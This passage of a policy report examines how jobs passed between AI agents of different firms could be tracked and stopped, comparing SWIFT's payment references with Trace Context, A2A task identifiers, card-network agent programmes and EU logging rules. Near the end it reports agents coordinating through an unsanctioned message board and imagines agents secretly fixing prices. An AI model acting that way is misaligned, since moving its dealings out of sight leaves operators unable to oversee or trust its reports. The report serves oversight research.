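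This works as long as the order isn't split. Suppose the furniture maker has only 30 tables ready and books two deliveries. When the first arrives, the carrier reports "delivered" under the order's reference, although the other ten tables are unfinished. Banks rarely have this problem because they normally pass on a payment whole. Even a cover payment has only two parts, and the banks know about both in advance.

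The carrier then puts the last ten tables in a container with goods for 12 other customers. If customs officers hold the container, one event delays 13 orders, each with its own reference. A single report listing all 13 might reveal each customer's order to the others, so the carrier would have to send a separate report for each order.

Repeated requests are also ambiguous. The furniture maker's agent asks the carrier to collect ten tables, gets no reply and asks again. The carrier now has two requests for ten tables under one reference and can't tell whether the second is a retry or a new batch. SWIFT's check for reused UETRs would not solve this, because two identical requests between agents may both be genuine.

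Finally, the hotel might switch from oak tables to walnut, and the agents might agree on a new price. Banks may deduct fees from a payment or convert its currency, but they may not change what the payment is for. Agents can have good reasons to renegotiate a job, so the reference has to show which version of the terms applies. Each firm could record a hash of the terms it accepted, as SWIFT does with remittance text. If the hashes differed, the firms would know that their orders differed, at least in wording.

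The order therefore needs an overall reference, and each smaller job needs its own reference linking it to the job it came from.

### Trace Context

Software engineers already have a standard for this kind of link. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), from the main standards body for the web, defines how to follow a request as it passes between computer programs. A program attaches a line of data called `traceparent` to the request:

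`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

The first two digits give the version. The next 32 are the trace identifier, which stays the same throughout and has as many digits as a UETR. The following 16 are the parent identifier, which each participating program replaces before sending its own request. The last two are flags that show, for example, whether the sender may have recorded the request.

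In the hotel's order, the requests might look like this, with the identifiers shortened:

| Request | Trace identifier | Parent identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel to furniture maker: 40 tables | 0af76519… | b7ad6b71… |
| Furniture maker to carrier: 30 tables | 0af76519… | 00f067aa… |
| Furniture maker to carrier: 10 tables | 0af76519… | b9c7c989… |
| Furniture maker to payment firm: US$12,000 | 0af76519… | 5d21e0f4… |

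The two deliveries now have different parent identifiers, so a status for one does not overwrite the other's. A repeated request would also get its own identifier, but the identifier would not show whether the furniture maker meant to send the request twice.

The shared container is harder, because `traceparent` holds only one trace and one parent. The carrier would have to attach the container to one of the 13 orders and use its own records to link it to the other 12.

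A `traceparent` also contains only the latest parent. The carrier can see that its request came from job 00f067aa…, but not that this job came from b7ad6b71…. That link is in the furniture maker's records. The trace identifier shows that the jobs belong together, but anyone reconstructing the full chain needs records from every firm.

Trace Context provides nowhere to keep those records, and firms may not have them all. Recording every request is expensive, so many monitoring systems keep only a sample. If each of the four firms independently recorded 10% of its requests, all four would have records of only one order in 10,000 (0.1⁴). The flag in `traceparent` lets the first firm ask the others to record the same orders it does, which would raise the share to 10% if they all complied. But W3C treats the flag as a recommendation, partly because a caller could misuse it to overload another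 firm's systems. gpi is meant to track every payment, so an agent tracker modelled on it would need a stricter rule.

### When a firm breaks the trace

If a request arrives without a valid `traceparent`, the receiving program starts a new trace. W3C also lets firms restart a trace to protect privacy, though it asks them to do so as little as possible.

Suppose the furniture maker restarts every trace that comes from outside. The hotel's trace then ends when its order reaches the furniture maker, and the carrier and the payment firm share a different trace identifier, which the hotel has never seen. If the hotel asks the carrier about 0af76519…, the carrier finds nothing. Only the furniture maker can connect the two traces, so the hotel has to send enquiries along the chain again. The same thing happens to a payment when an intermediary wrongly replaces its UETR, but W3C's standard allows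 the furniture maker to restart the trace.

The furniture maker may have a good commercial reason not to pass on a shared trace identifier. If the hotel and the carrier both had it, they could compare records. The hotel might then learn what the furniture maker pays for delivery, or book the carrier directly next time. W3C calls such privacy concerns "theoretical rather than practical", but it was writing mainly about parts of software applications, and separate firms have more to gain from comparing records.

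A trace can also break by accident. In February 2026 a programmer submitted fixes to kagent, a system for running AI agents, because its controller was dropping `traceparent` from requests to the agents (syn-zhu, 2026).

Forgery is another risk, because an outsider can deliberately reuse trace identifiers to make monitoring data useless. The risk is lower for SWIFT, which knows which bank sent each message, than for a public web service, which may accept requests from anyone. W3C suggests that firms could treat requests from authenticated senders differently.

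### What OpenTelemetry adds

Two programs can share a trace identifier and still describe the same event in different words. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names for the data that programs record about their work. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers the spans (records of single operations in a trace) for creating and calling an agent. The spring 2026 version includes the agent's name, version and identifier, the model it uses and an identifier for the conversation, but it does not list an identifier for a task that several companies share.

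These conventions are unfinished. According to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, published by the software company TrueFoundry, OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had not officially released them by 21 August. They were still marked "Development", so field names could change. Wang adds that developers have to build the recording into each program.

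For the hotel, this means the carrier's agent could use all the right field names and still send its data only to the carrier. AGNTCY's *Observe SDK*, the documentation for a toolkit that monitors groups of agents, warns that when independent agents record their work in isolation, each produces a separate, fragmented trace.

The conventions also describe only what an agent did, not whether its output was good. A small open-source project, a2a-settlement, tries to add this with *otel-agent-provenance*, which records where an output came from, which agents contributed to it and whether it met the agreed criteria.

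### Agent2Agent has point-to-point references

Agents from different companies also need a common way to give each other work. Google launched the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) for this purpose in April 2025. Version 1.0 became final in March 2026, and the Agentic AI Foundation took over the project in August. More than 150 organisations support the protocol, according to *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026).

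A UETR starts with the payer's side and travels down the chain. A2A also gives every task an identifier, but according to the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the agent that receives a request creates it, and the agent that sends the request may not supply one for a new task. The identifier goes back only to the agent that sent the request.

A2A also has a context identifier, which groups related tasks. An agent may accept one that the other side supplies, but it can refuse.

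The documentation of one supplier shows what this does to a chain. In MuleSoft's *Using A2A Protocol in Agent Networks*, each "broker", an agent that passes work to others, creates new task and context identifiers for the requests it receives. It keeps a private list matching them to the identifiers it gets from the next agent. Applied to the hotel's order:

| Between | Task identifier | Who can see it |
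|---|---|---|
| Hotel and furniture maker | T-104 | Hotel, furniture maker |
| Furniture maker and carrier, first delivery | T-77 | Furniture maker, carrier |
| Furniture maker and carrier, second delivery | T-81 | Furniture maker, carrier |
| Furniture maker and payment firm | T-9350 | Furniture maker, payment firm |

Banks' references worked much the same way before gpi, but A2A's designers intended agents to be opaque to each other. An agent can use another's services without seeing its tools, plans or memory, which makes it easier for rival companies to work together.

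Even if the furniture maker gave the hotel the number T-77, the hotel should not be able to look up the task. In the second part of the guide, Ghumare explains that knowing a task identifier should not be enough to gain access, and that agents should not reveal whether a task exists to anyone who isn't allowed to see it. Any shared tracker would need a similar rule, because a reference that passes through many firms cannot also serve as a password.

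Developers could add a shared reference without redesigning A2A, since its messages have a free-form field for extra data and the protocol allows optional extensions. An existing extension from Aion sends `traceparent` down the chain, but Aion advises agents not to return trace data to the caller, so firms have to compare their records in a shared monitoring system. *A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025), on Google's developer blog, describes another extension that does return a log of the called agent's steps, which the caller can nest inside its own log.

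With the second extension, the hotel could see the carrier's steps in the furniture maker's log without connecting to the carrier. But this works only if both the furniture maker and the carrier support it, and the furniture maker might prefer not to reveal which carrier it uses. If one firm does not take part, the hotel cannot see anything beyond that firm, as was the case for banks using gpi while it was voluntary.

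*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* proposes a record combining the two kinds of identifier. Each agent would log a workflow identifier for the whole job, identifiers for its own step and the step before, the A2A task identifier, both agents' identities and the outcome. The record fits the hotel's order well, except for the shared container. But it is only a format for each firm's own log, so the firms would still need to agree to share their entries.

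### When is an agent's task done?

A2A version 1.0 has nine task states. Two mean the task is active (submitted and working), and two mean it is paused until someone supplies information or authorisation. Four are final: completed, failed, cancelled and rejected. The ninth, "unspecified", is a placeholder.

Several of these states resemble gpi's codes. "Input required" serves the same purpose as G003, the code for a bank that is waiting for documents. An agent may return "Rejected" even after it has started work on a task, according to Google Cloud's *REST Resource*.

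The important difference is that an agent's report of "completed" can be a matter of opinion. When a bank reports that it has credited an account, it is reporting an entry in its own ledger, and that entry makes the money available. The report can be false, but everyone agrees on what would make it true. When the furniture maker's agent reports "completed", it is giving its opinion that 40 tables in a hotel lobby match what the hotel ordered.

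The A2A documentation partly reflects this. *Life of a Task* leaves the client to decide what counts as an acceptable result, but a finished task cannot be reopened. If the hotel wants three scratched tables replaced, its agent has to start a new task in the same context, and the original stays "completed". This keeps the history tidy, but someone who counts completed tasks would count the original as a success.

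A minimal list for a shared tracker could have six statuses, with both sides reporting:

| Status | Who reports it | What the report must include |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Firm doing the job | Which version of the terms it accepted |
| Waiting | Firm doing the job | Who has to act, and by when |
| Delivered | Firm doing the job | What it handed over |
| Confirmed | Firm that ordered the job | Whether it checked the result or let the deadline pass |
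| Disputed | Firm that ordered the job | What is wrong |
| Stopped | Either firm | The reason, and what still has to be reversed |

"Waiting" includes a name and a deadline because a payer who sees G003 often knows neither. "Confirmed" has to distinguish a check from silence, since otherwise a supplier could look reliable just because its customers' agents never inspected anything.

The list can be tested on the hotel's order:

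| Day | What happens | Job | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Furniture maker agrees to supply 40 oak tables | Order | Accepted |
| 1 | Payment firm collects US$12,000 and the furniture maker checks its account | Payment | Delivered, then confirmed |
| 4 | Carrier brings 30 tables | First delivery | Delivered |
| 5 | Furniture maker accepts the carrier's proof of delivery | First delivery | Confirmed |
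| 6 | Customs officers ask for the hotel's tax number | Second delivery | Waiting |
| 9 | Carrier brings the last ten tables | Second delivery | Delivered |
| 9 | Furniture maker considers its work finished | Order | Delivered |
| 10 | Hotel finds three scratched tables from the first delivery | Order | Disputed |

The list can handle the split delivery and the customs delay. It also keeps both the furniture maker's "delivered" and the hotel's "disputed" in the order's history.

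The furniture maker confirmed the first delivery on day 5 from the carrier's paperwork, before the hotel had unpacked the tables. The tracker now shows a confirmed delivery inside a disputed order, though both firms reported honestly. The furniture maker could wait for the hotel to accept or reject the tables before confirming, but then the carrier might wait much longer to be paid. The tracker would still not show whether the scratches came from the workshop or the truck.

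The furniture maker and the hotel have to report the order's status themselves, because the tracker can't reliably work it out from the smaller jobs. If the first carrier fails and the furniture maker finds another, one delivery is "stopped" but the order is fine. The order can also be in dispute even though every delivery is confirmed.

The payment's status resolves even less of this. The furniture maker could have a perfect record of a valid US$12,000 payment for the wrong tables. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an audit record for agents must cover much more than the payment. It proposes an "evidence envelope" that links the payment to the quote, the signed mandate showing what the agent was allowed to spend, the receipt for the service and the outcome of any escalation.

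### One tracker, many records or a shared ledger

The firms could report to a central tracker, keep their own records and match them after a problem, or write to a shared ledger. No agent system has tested all three on the same work, so the comparison below is an inference:

| | Central tracker | Separate records, matched later | Shared ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | One connection per firm, plus an operator to fund | Cheap to start, expensive for each dispute | Several firms store and check the same entries |
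| Confidentiality | Operator sees who works with whom | Firms disclose records only when asked | Depends on who can read entries, which are hard to delete |
| Weak point | The operator | Any firm that holds the only link between two others | Shared software, and whoever controls membership |

Separate records are the natural starting point because firms already keep logs. If only a few orders in a thousand go wrong, it may be cheaper to investigate those than to report on all of them. But matching them works only if every firm keeps its records long enough. MuleSoft's brokers keep a conversation for 24 hours by default and 30 days at most. That limit applies to the agent's working memory and isn't meant as an audit policy, but a firm that used this memory as its record could easily lose the history of a furniture order before the customer complained. If the furniture maker went bankrupt,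 the list connecting T-104 to T-77 might also be lost.

A central tracker avoids this and gives the hotel an answer within seconds. But it would be more intrusive than SWIFT's. Payment messages show who paid whom, while agents' records could show what a company is buying, which suppliers turned it down and what it was willing to pay. Governments have obtained data from SWIFT and made it exclude banks, and they could put the same pressure on the operator of an agent tracker.

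*Building Trust in Autonomous Commerce* proposes a shared timeline of events that nobody can alter unnoticed. This would help if the hotel suspected the furniture maker of rewriting its logs after the complaint, but not if the first entry was wrong. In the scenario from *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, the agents anchored their record on a blockchain at 09:58:33, more than seven minutes after they finished sending the payments. The anchor can show that nobody changed the record after that time, but not that the entries were correct.

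A shared timeline also has to put events in order. Suppose the hotel cancels at 14:01 and the carrier loads the tables at 14:02, but the carrier's clock is two minutes slow and records 14:00. The timeline would then show the loading before the cancellation. A central tracker can timestamp every report using its own clock, but this gives the order in which the reports arrived, which may differ from the order of events.

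A mixture looks most practical. Each firm would keep its detailed records and send the tracker only the references, the status, the time and a hash of the details. In a dispute, a firm could hand over the details and anyone could check them against the hash. If the details were easy to guess, such as "40 oak tables", the firm would have to add a secret random number before hashing them. The operator would still learn who works with whom, but not what they buy or at what price. The arrangement would fail if a firm lost its records.

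### Could a reference stop the work?

A2A already lets one agent ask another to cancel a task. According to the specification, "success is not guaranteed", because the task may be finished or at a stage where the second agent cannot cancel it.

The hotel's agent can only cancel T-104, its task with the furniture maker. The furniture maker's agent then has to cancel T-77, T-81 and T-9350 separately. Banks chased payments in a similar way before stop and recall. Software can pass on a cancellation as quickly as it passed on the order, but the cancellation still may not catch up. If every agent takes two seconds to forward either message, a cancellation sent ten seconds after the order stays ten seconds behind it. It catches up only when the order reaches an agent that takes longer to forward it.

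With a shared reference, the hotel could instead put the whole order on a stop list. Every agent would check the list before taking a step it could not easily reverse, such as collecting money or loading a truck. One lookup would cover all the smaller jobs, including any that an agent created after the hotel sent the request. It would miss any part of the order whose reference a firm had replaced.

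This could work at machine speed, since a computer can check a list in a fraction of a second. But if agents used a copy of the list that they updated every five seconds, a stop request could take effect five seconds late. Checking the central list every time would avoid that delay, but if the list became unavailable, agents would have to either stop all their work or carry on without the check.

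SWIFT can enforce its block because payment messages pass through its network. A2A agents can contact each other directly over the web, with no operator in between to refuse a message. A stop list would therefore stop only agents whose owners had built them to check it. It would be most useful at the payment firm and the carrier, which take the most costly steps and could refuse to act on any listed order.

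The block should apply only to the order, not to everything connected with it. If the carrier held the shared container because one hotel had cancelled ten tables, it would delay 12 other customers. Stopping a job can also be worse than finishing it. The hotel might have paid for tables that are now stuck at a port, incurring storage charges. "Stop" would have to mean that agents start nothing new and bring existing work to a safe point, which takes more judgement than rejecting a message.

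Some steps cannot be undone. Cancelling the order does not restore timber that the furniture maker has already cut. The carrier can delete the hotel's address and tax number but cannot prove that nobody copied them. The payment firm can send the money back if the furniture maker agrees, but this is a new payment and the fees may be lost. Two agents working in milliseconds could complete all the irreversible parts of a digital job, such as sending a confidential file, before anyone noticed a mistake.

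Pausing before such steps is safer. An A2A agent can stop a task and ask for authorisation, and Ghumare explains that each agent can pass the request up the chain to the one that gave it the work. The hotel could require its approval for any payment above US$20,000. If its agent ordered 400 tables by mistake, the payment firm's request to collect US$120,000 would wait for a person at the hotel to approve or reject it. That would protect the hotel's money, but the furniture maker might already have bought the wood.

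## Who could require the operators of AI agents to report?

No organisation can yet make the operators of AI agents report as SWIFT made banks report. Card networks come closest because they can refuse an agent's payment, but their programmes check who the agent is and what it may buy, not what happened to the order. From December 2027, EU law will require some AI systems to keep logs, but it does not require different firms' logs to be compatible.

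### What made SWIFT's rule possible

SWIFT could require reporting because four conditions held. Applying them to AI agents is an inference, since the comparison does not appear in the sources on agents.

| Condition | Banks on SWIFT | AI agents today |
|---|---|---|
| A network that nearly everyone needs | SWIFT can reject a payment instruction | Agents can contact each other directly over the web |
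| Known and supervised members | Mostly supervised financial institutions | Anyone can run an agent |
| A compulsory yearly update | Banks must adopt it to keep using the network | Developers decide whether and when to update |
| Benefits from other members' reports | Most banks both send and receive payments | Buyers benefit most, while suppliers do most of the reporting |

Individual agents are hard to register. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that one model can run as many copies at once and that agents by default may keep no memory between sessions, so an identity has nothing lasting to attach to. A scheme could register operators instead, since the furniture maker in the earlier example is one company however many agents it runs. But no regulator supervises its agents, whereas a Nigerian bank that ignored SWIFT's notice about confirmations also heard from its central bank.

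There may also be far more participants to track. According to *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026), one voluntary registry, Agentverse, listed over 36,000 agents by March 2026, about three times the number of institutions on SWIFT.

An update that isn't compulsory can take a long time to spread. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Border Gateway Protocol, which internet networks use to exchange information about where to send traffic. The protocol cannot verify that information. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider that wanted to block YouTube within the country accidentally took the site down worldwide. A verifiable version exists, but networks have been slow to adopt it, partly because it brings little benefit until many others have switched too.

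Some operators would benefit more than others from reporting, but the benefits could still be enough to persuade them all to do it. A carrier that takes many orders and places few would spend more time reporting than looking up others' reports. It might accept this if its customers paid sooner once they could see that it had delivered.

### Who could refuse what

| Candidate | What it can refuse | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
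|---|---|---|---|
| Card networks | A card payment | Agents that pay by card | Jobs paid by bank transfer, and agents that pass for people |
| Protocol bodies | Nothing | Developers who adopt the protocol | Everyone else |
| Cloud and model providers | Computing power or access to a model | Their customers | Firms that run open models on their own machines |
| Large buyers | An order | Their suppliers and, by contract, subcontractors | Trade between small firms |
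| Governments | Permission to do business | Firms within their jurisdiction | Many foreign operators |

**Card networks.** Mastercard requires agents to register and pass verification before they can pay through Agent Pay, a programme it launched in 2025 (Business Wire). In Australia, where Agent Pay started in January 2026, the merchant and the banks on both sides can see that an agent made the purchase. Visa published its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. Under the protocol, approved agents sign their requests cryptographically so that merchants' websites can distinguish them from malicious bots. Such rules could spread widely, since more than 175 million merchant locations accept Visa cards, according to Visa's *From bot to buyer*.

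The networks are also starting to record what the customer authorised. In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026), Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. According to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*, Verifiable Intent creates an audit trail that all parties can consult in a dispute. The trail could help settle what the hotel had authorised, but not what had arrived. None of these announcements describes a duty to report the outcome of an order.

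Merchants also make many of the decisions about which agents to refuse. Mastercard says its framework lets them block untrusted traffic, and Payment Expert (2026) reports that merchants using Visa's protocol keep control over how agents access their sites. But a merchant has little reason to turn away an unregistered agent that is ready to pay.

A network that set strict rules on its own could lose business to a more lenient one, so it matters that rivals have begun to cooperate. The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026) describes common standards for recognising agents, under which each company keeps its own risk controls. Adams (2026) reported in *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group* that about two dozen firms are working on common rules for authorisation. EMVCo, the technical body behind card specifications,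 has released a draft framework for card payments made by agents.

The foundation that runs the A2A protocol could add a mandatory job reference to the next version, but it could not reject messages that lack one. It would influence developers mainly through the standard software tools. If these attached a reference automatically, most developers would probably leave it in place.

This works less well if the tools differ. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, warns that major vendors may adopt incompatible standards. No institution clearly has the job of making their identity systems work together. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST began an initiative on agent standards that covers interoperability, security and testing, but NIST does not run a network on which it could enforce those standards.

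**Cloud and model providers.** Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) explain in *Visibility into AI Agents* that a company that runs agents for its customers can already see their inputs and outputs, so it can attach identifiers, watch for problems and keep logs. They add that a cloud company could ask customers with very large deployments to prove that they do the same. A few providers could reach thousands of operators this way.

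However, an operator can run an open model on its own hardware, or combine models from several providers so that none of them sees the whole agent. Providers also compete on confidentiality, and some have offered business customers services without logging. Even with full logs, the furniture maker's provider would see only that the agent had written "delivered".

A large buyer, such as a hotel chain, could refuse to order from any supplier that does not report under the buyer's order reference, and could require the supplier to put the same term in its contract with the carrier. The buyer could thus demand the outcome report that the card networks do not ask for. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) expected that large corporations could press for identifiers by avoiding AI systems without them. Public examples of buyers demanding outcome reports from agents are hard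 to find.

If each buyer set its own reporting requirements, a carrier with 50 large customers might have to report to 50 trackers in 50 formats, much as companies with several banks received payment-tracking data in a different format from each.

A government can require reports from firms that no buyer or card network would exclude, and can punish false reports. So far, governments have mostly issued guidance or required individual firms to keep logs. In January 2026, Singapore published a voluntary governance framework for agents, which *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* describes as the first national one. The framework states that organisations remain legally responsible for what their agents do, whether or not they follow it.

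### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and major changes to the system, support monitoring after it goes on the market, and help monitor its operation, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*.

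Article 19 requires the company that provides the system to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains that Article 26(6) puts a similar duty on the organisation that uses the system.

An amendment in 2026 postponed these duties:

| High-risk systems | Examples | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III | Hiring, credit scoring | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
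| Annex I | AI in medical devices or machinery | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

*Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the new dates. An agent that orders tables for a hotel would almost certainly fall outside both groups, so the logging duty would still not cover most everyday trade between agents even after 2028.

The EU also has a register of AI systems. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), it records that a system exists and who provides it. It would not show which firm had given a particular job to which other firm.

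China's AI Safety and Governance Framework 2.0 tells operators of large-model services to keep logs of system and user activity. A Chinese cybersecurity agency recommends keeping complete operational logs for agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source tool. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes regulators as converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct an AI system's decisions.

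### Must different firms' logs be linkable?

None of these rules explicitly requires one firm's logs to be linkable to another's. *Agentic process evidence* notes that the AI Act does not even specify a format for the log of a single agent session.

Suppose an employer's agent sends 200 job applications to a screening company's agent. The employer logs the batch as H-31, and the screening company logs it as S-902. Both keep their logs for six months, as the law requires. If a rejected applicant complains, an investigator has to establish that H-31 and S-902 are the same batch. The law's logging articles do not explicitly require either firm to record the other's number.

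*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs are inadequate for high-risk work shared between people and AI, because they typically record inputs, outputs and errors, while many serious failures come from confusion over who delegated what or who was supposed to check it. It proposes a minimum record of the interactions between people and AI. Such a record would solve the investigator's problem if it also had to include a shared reference.

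Separate records have already slowed an investigation. In 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, investigated an attack on its systems while OpenAI separately investigated unusual activity in one of its tests. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), the source of the attack became clear only when the two investigations connected. The attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene.

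### What researchers propose

Most proposals would make it easier to find out who is responsible for an agent, but would not by themselves show whether a job is finished.

*Visibility into AI Agents* assesses three measures: identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Monitoring can stop a clear violation as it happens, without anyone storing the conversation. Logs help investigators afterwards, but they are more intrusive, so Chan and colleagues would match their level of detail to the risk.

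*IDs for AI Systems* proposes an identifier for each instance of an AI system, roughly one chat session or one running agent. The identifier has one part for the system and one for the instance, and it links to any instances that created this instance or were created by it. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to make scam calls, and the agent creates helper agents at several AI companies. Police who investigate one helper's call can follow the links to the original agent and its user.

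An attacker could copy an honest agent's identifier, so Chan and colleagues also want proof that an identifier belongs to the agent using it. They recommend limited experiments and suggest that services restrict agents without identifiers rather than exclude them, for example by limiting their number of requests. SWIFT was much stricter with payments that lacked a UETR.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al.) describes how an operator could be identifiable without being publicly named. A trusted intermediary could hold the operator's legal name and reveal it only when necessary, such as for a lawsuit. The paper also proposes that firms and their agents report incidents involving the agents they deal with. Such reports matter for agents that run on private computers, where no cloud or model provider can monitor them. For example, a hotel could report a missing delivery even if the carrier's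 agent reported nothing.

Later papers call for legal requirements. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes requiring agents that take economically significant actions to have a registered legal identity, and businesses to check it before dealing with them. A business that failed to check might share liability for any harm the agent caused, and unregistered agents might lose access to the financial system. Every business would then have a reason to refuse unregistered agents, so the scheme would not need a single network to exclude them.

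*Law at the Speed of AI* describes a proposal by Werbach, who prefers to reward registration. Basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier. Operators who also recorded the agent's purpose, data access and degree of autonomy would receive legal protections.

*Who Owns This Agent?* proposes tracing on request. A firm that suffers harm would send the responsible vendor details of what happened, and the vendor would find the agent run that caused it. Agents would not have to reveal their operators all the time, so this is more private and probably cheaper than constant reporting. But the hotel would get no warning of a stalled order, and the request would fail if the vendor had deleted the logs.

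These ideas have had little testing. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to tell whether agent identity schemes would work at scale.

### Objections to compulsory reporting

Reporting raises a privacy problem because, as agents take over people's errands and work, a record of what an agent does becomes a record of its user's life. A few cloud companies dominate their market, and *Visibility into AI Agents* warns that monitoring their customers would therefore amount to monitoring much of society. One safeguard is a threshold. The US futures regulator collects identifying details on traders above a certain size, and an agent tracker could likewise cover a US$12,000 furniture order but not a lunch order.

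Technical safeguards have limits too. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) examines a Chinese system in which two agencies each hold part of the information needed to identify an agent's owner. Neither agency can identify the owner alone, nor can the companies that deal with the agent, but the state can compel both agencies. According to the paper, the design is defensible only where the authority that traces owners is credibly constrained. Registration is voluntary under current law.

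*The Integrator Advantage* (2026) lists 14 things that a small or medium-sized company should have before it puts an agent into production, including a register of agents, an audit trail, an incident process and a kill switch. Outcome reports would add to this list and its cost. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests a free service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which automatically issues security certificates to websites. This would make identifiers cheap, but a small developer would still have to pay someone to resolve a disputed delivery.

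**Concentration of power.** If important services accepted only agents from approved providers, users might have to choose one of those providers even if it logged too much or didn't suit their work well. A dominant company could also refuse to recognise its rivals' identifiers. *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes the most valuable position in business payments as shifting towards those who decide what the software may do. Banks accepted one tracker partly because they jointly owned its operator, SWIFT, but firms that use agents own no equivalent.

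*Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. A 2009 study found that certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones, perhaps because untrustworthy sites had more reason to want the badge. A register of agents with equally weak checks could also attract untrustworthy applicants and give false reassurance about them.

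### What agents leave out of the record

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that coordinated through an unsanctioned message board.

In a scheme that relies on reports, a clean record therefore doesn't prove that nothing else happened. A bank can check its own ledger before it confirms a credit, but an agent's operator might report everything it knows and still miss arrangements its agents made elsewhere. For example, two furniture makers' agents could secretly agree on a price for tables, and every status their operators sent to the hotel would still be accurate.

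Operators would need evidence that does not come from the agents, such as network logs, payment records and a customer's inspection of the goods. But Reid and colleagues point out that a company can have a full view of its own agents and still miss a harmful pattern that spans several companies. They recommend that firms working under common rules share incident reports and combine their data to look for such patterns.

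### A possible order of adoption

SWIFT began with volunteers, then put a reference on every payment and offered free reporting before it made reports compulsory. A similar sequence for agents might look like this:

| Step | Who could start it | Condition that might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Firms in one trade agree on references, statuses and a jointly owned tracker | Large buyers | A small group handles most of the trade |
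| 2. Software attaches the reference to every job by default | Protocol bodies and model providers | Rival systems preserve the same reference |
| 3. Small firms can report for free | The tracker's owners | Larger users will pay for the service |
| 4. Agents cannot pay by card for a job without a reference | Card networks | Agents cannot easily pay another way |
| 5. Firms must report the outcome of each job | Large buyers, or governments for high-risk uses | The tracker can tell when a report is missing |

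The first step needs more complete participation than gpi did. If 80% of firms joined at random, all four firms in the hotel's order would be members in only 41% of cases (0.8⁴), compared with 64% for a payment between two banks. Freight, for example, would be a sensible trade to start in, because the same large firms often work together and a finished job leaves physical evidence.

A default reference is weaker than SWIFT's rule because an operator can remove it. The furniture maker would have less reason to remove it if the tracker showed the hotel only the status, without the carrier's name.

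Free reporting is harder to fund for a new tracker than it was for SWIFT, which already had paying gpi members when it opened its free website. The new tracker's operator would have to persuade large buyers to pay while it covered only a few of their suppliers.

Card networks could enforce the reference by refusing payments that lack it, but the hotel might then pay by bank transfer instead. Merchants that lost sales would also press the networks to relent. A network could begin by rewarding payments that carry a reference, for example with better protection in disputes. This would test whether firms find the reference useful before anyone blocks a payment.

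The duty to report outcomes is the step most likely to fail. SWIFT knows which bank owes a confirmation because it delivered the payment instruction. An agent tracker would have no record that the carrier owed a report unless the furniture maker had reported giving it the job. If the furniture maker used a second carrier without reporting it, the order's record could look complete even though the second carrier was missing.

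Losing search also wouldn't be much of a penalty for a supplier that rarely looks anything up. The hotel could instead hold back part of the payment until the outcome report arrived. Like fines for banks, this could encourage the supplier to report too early, so the hotel would have to inspect the tables before paying the rest.
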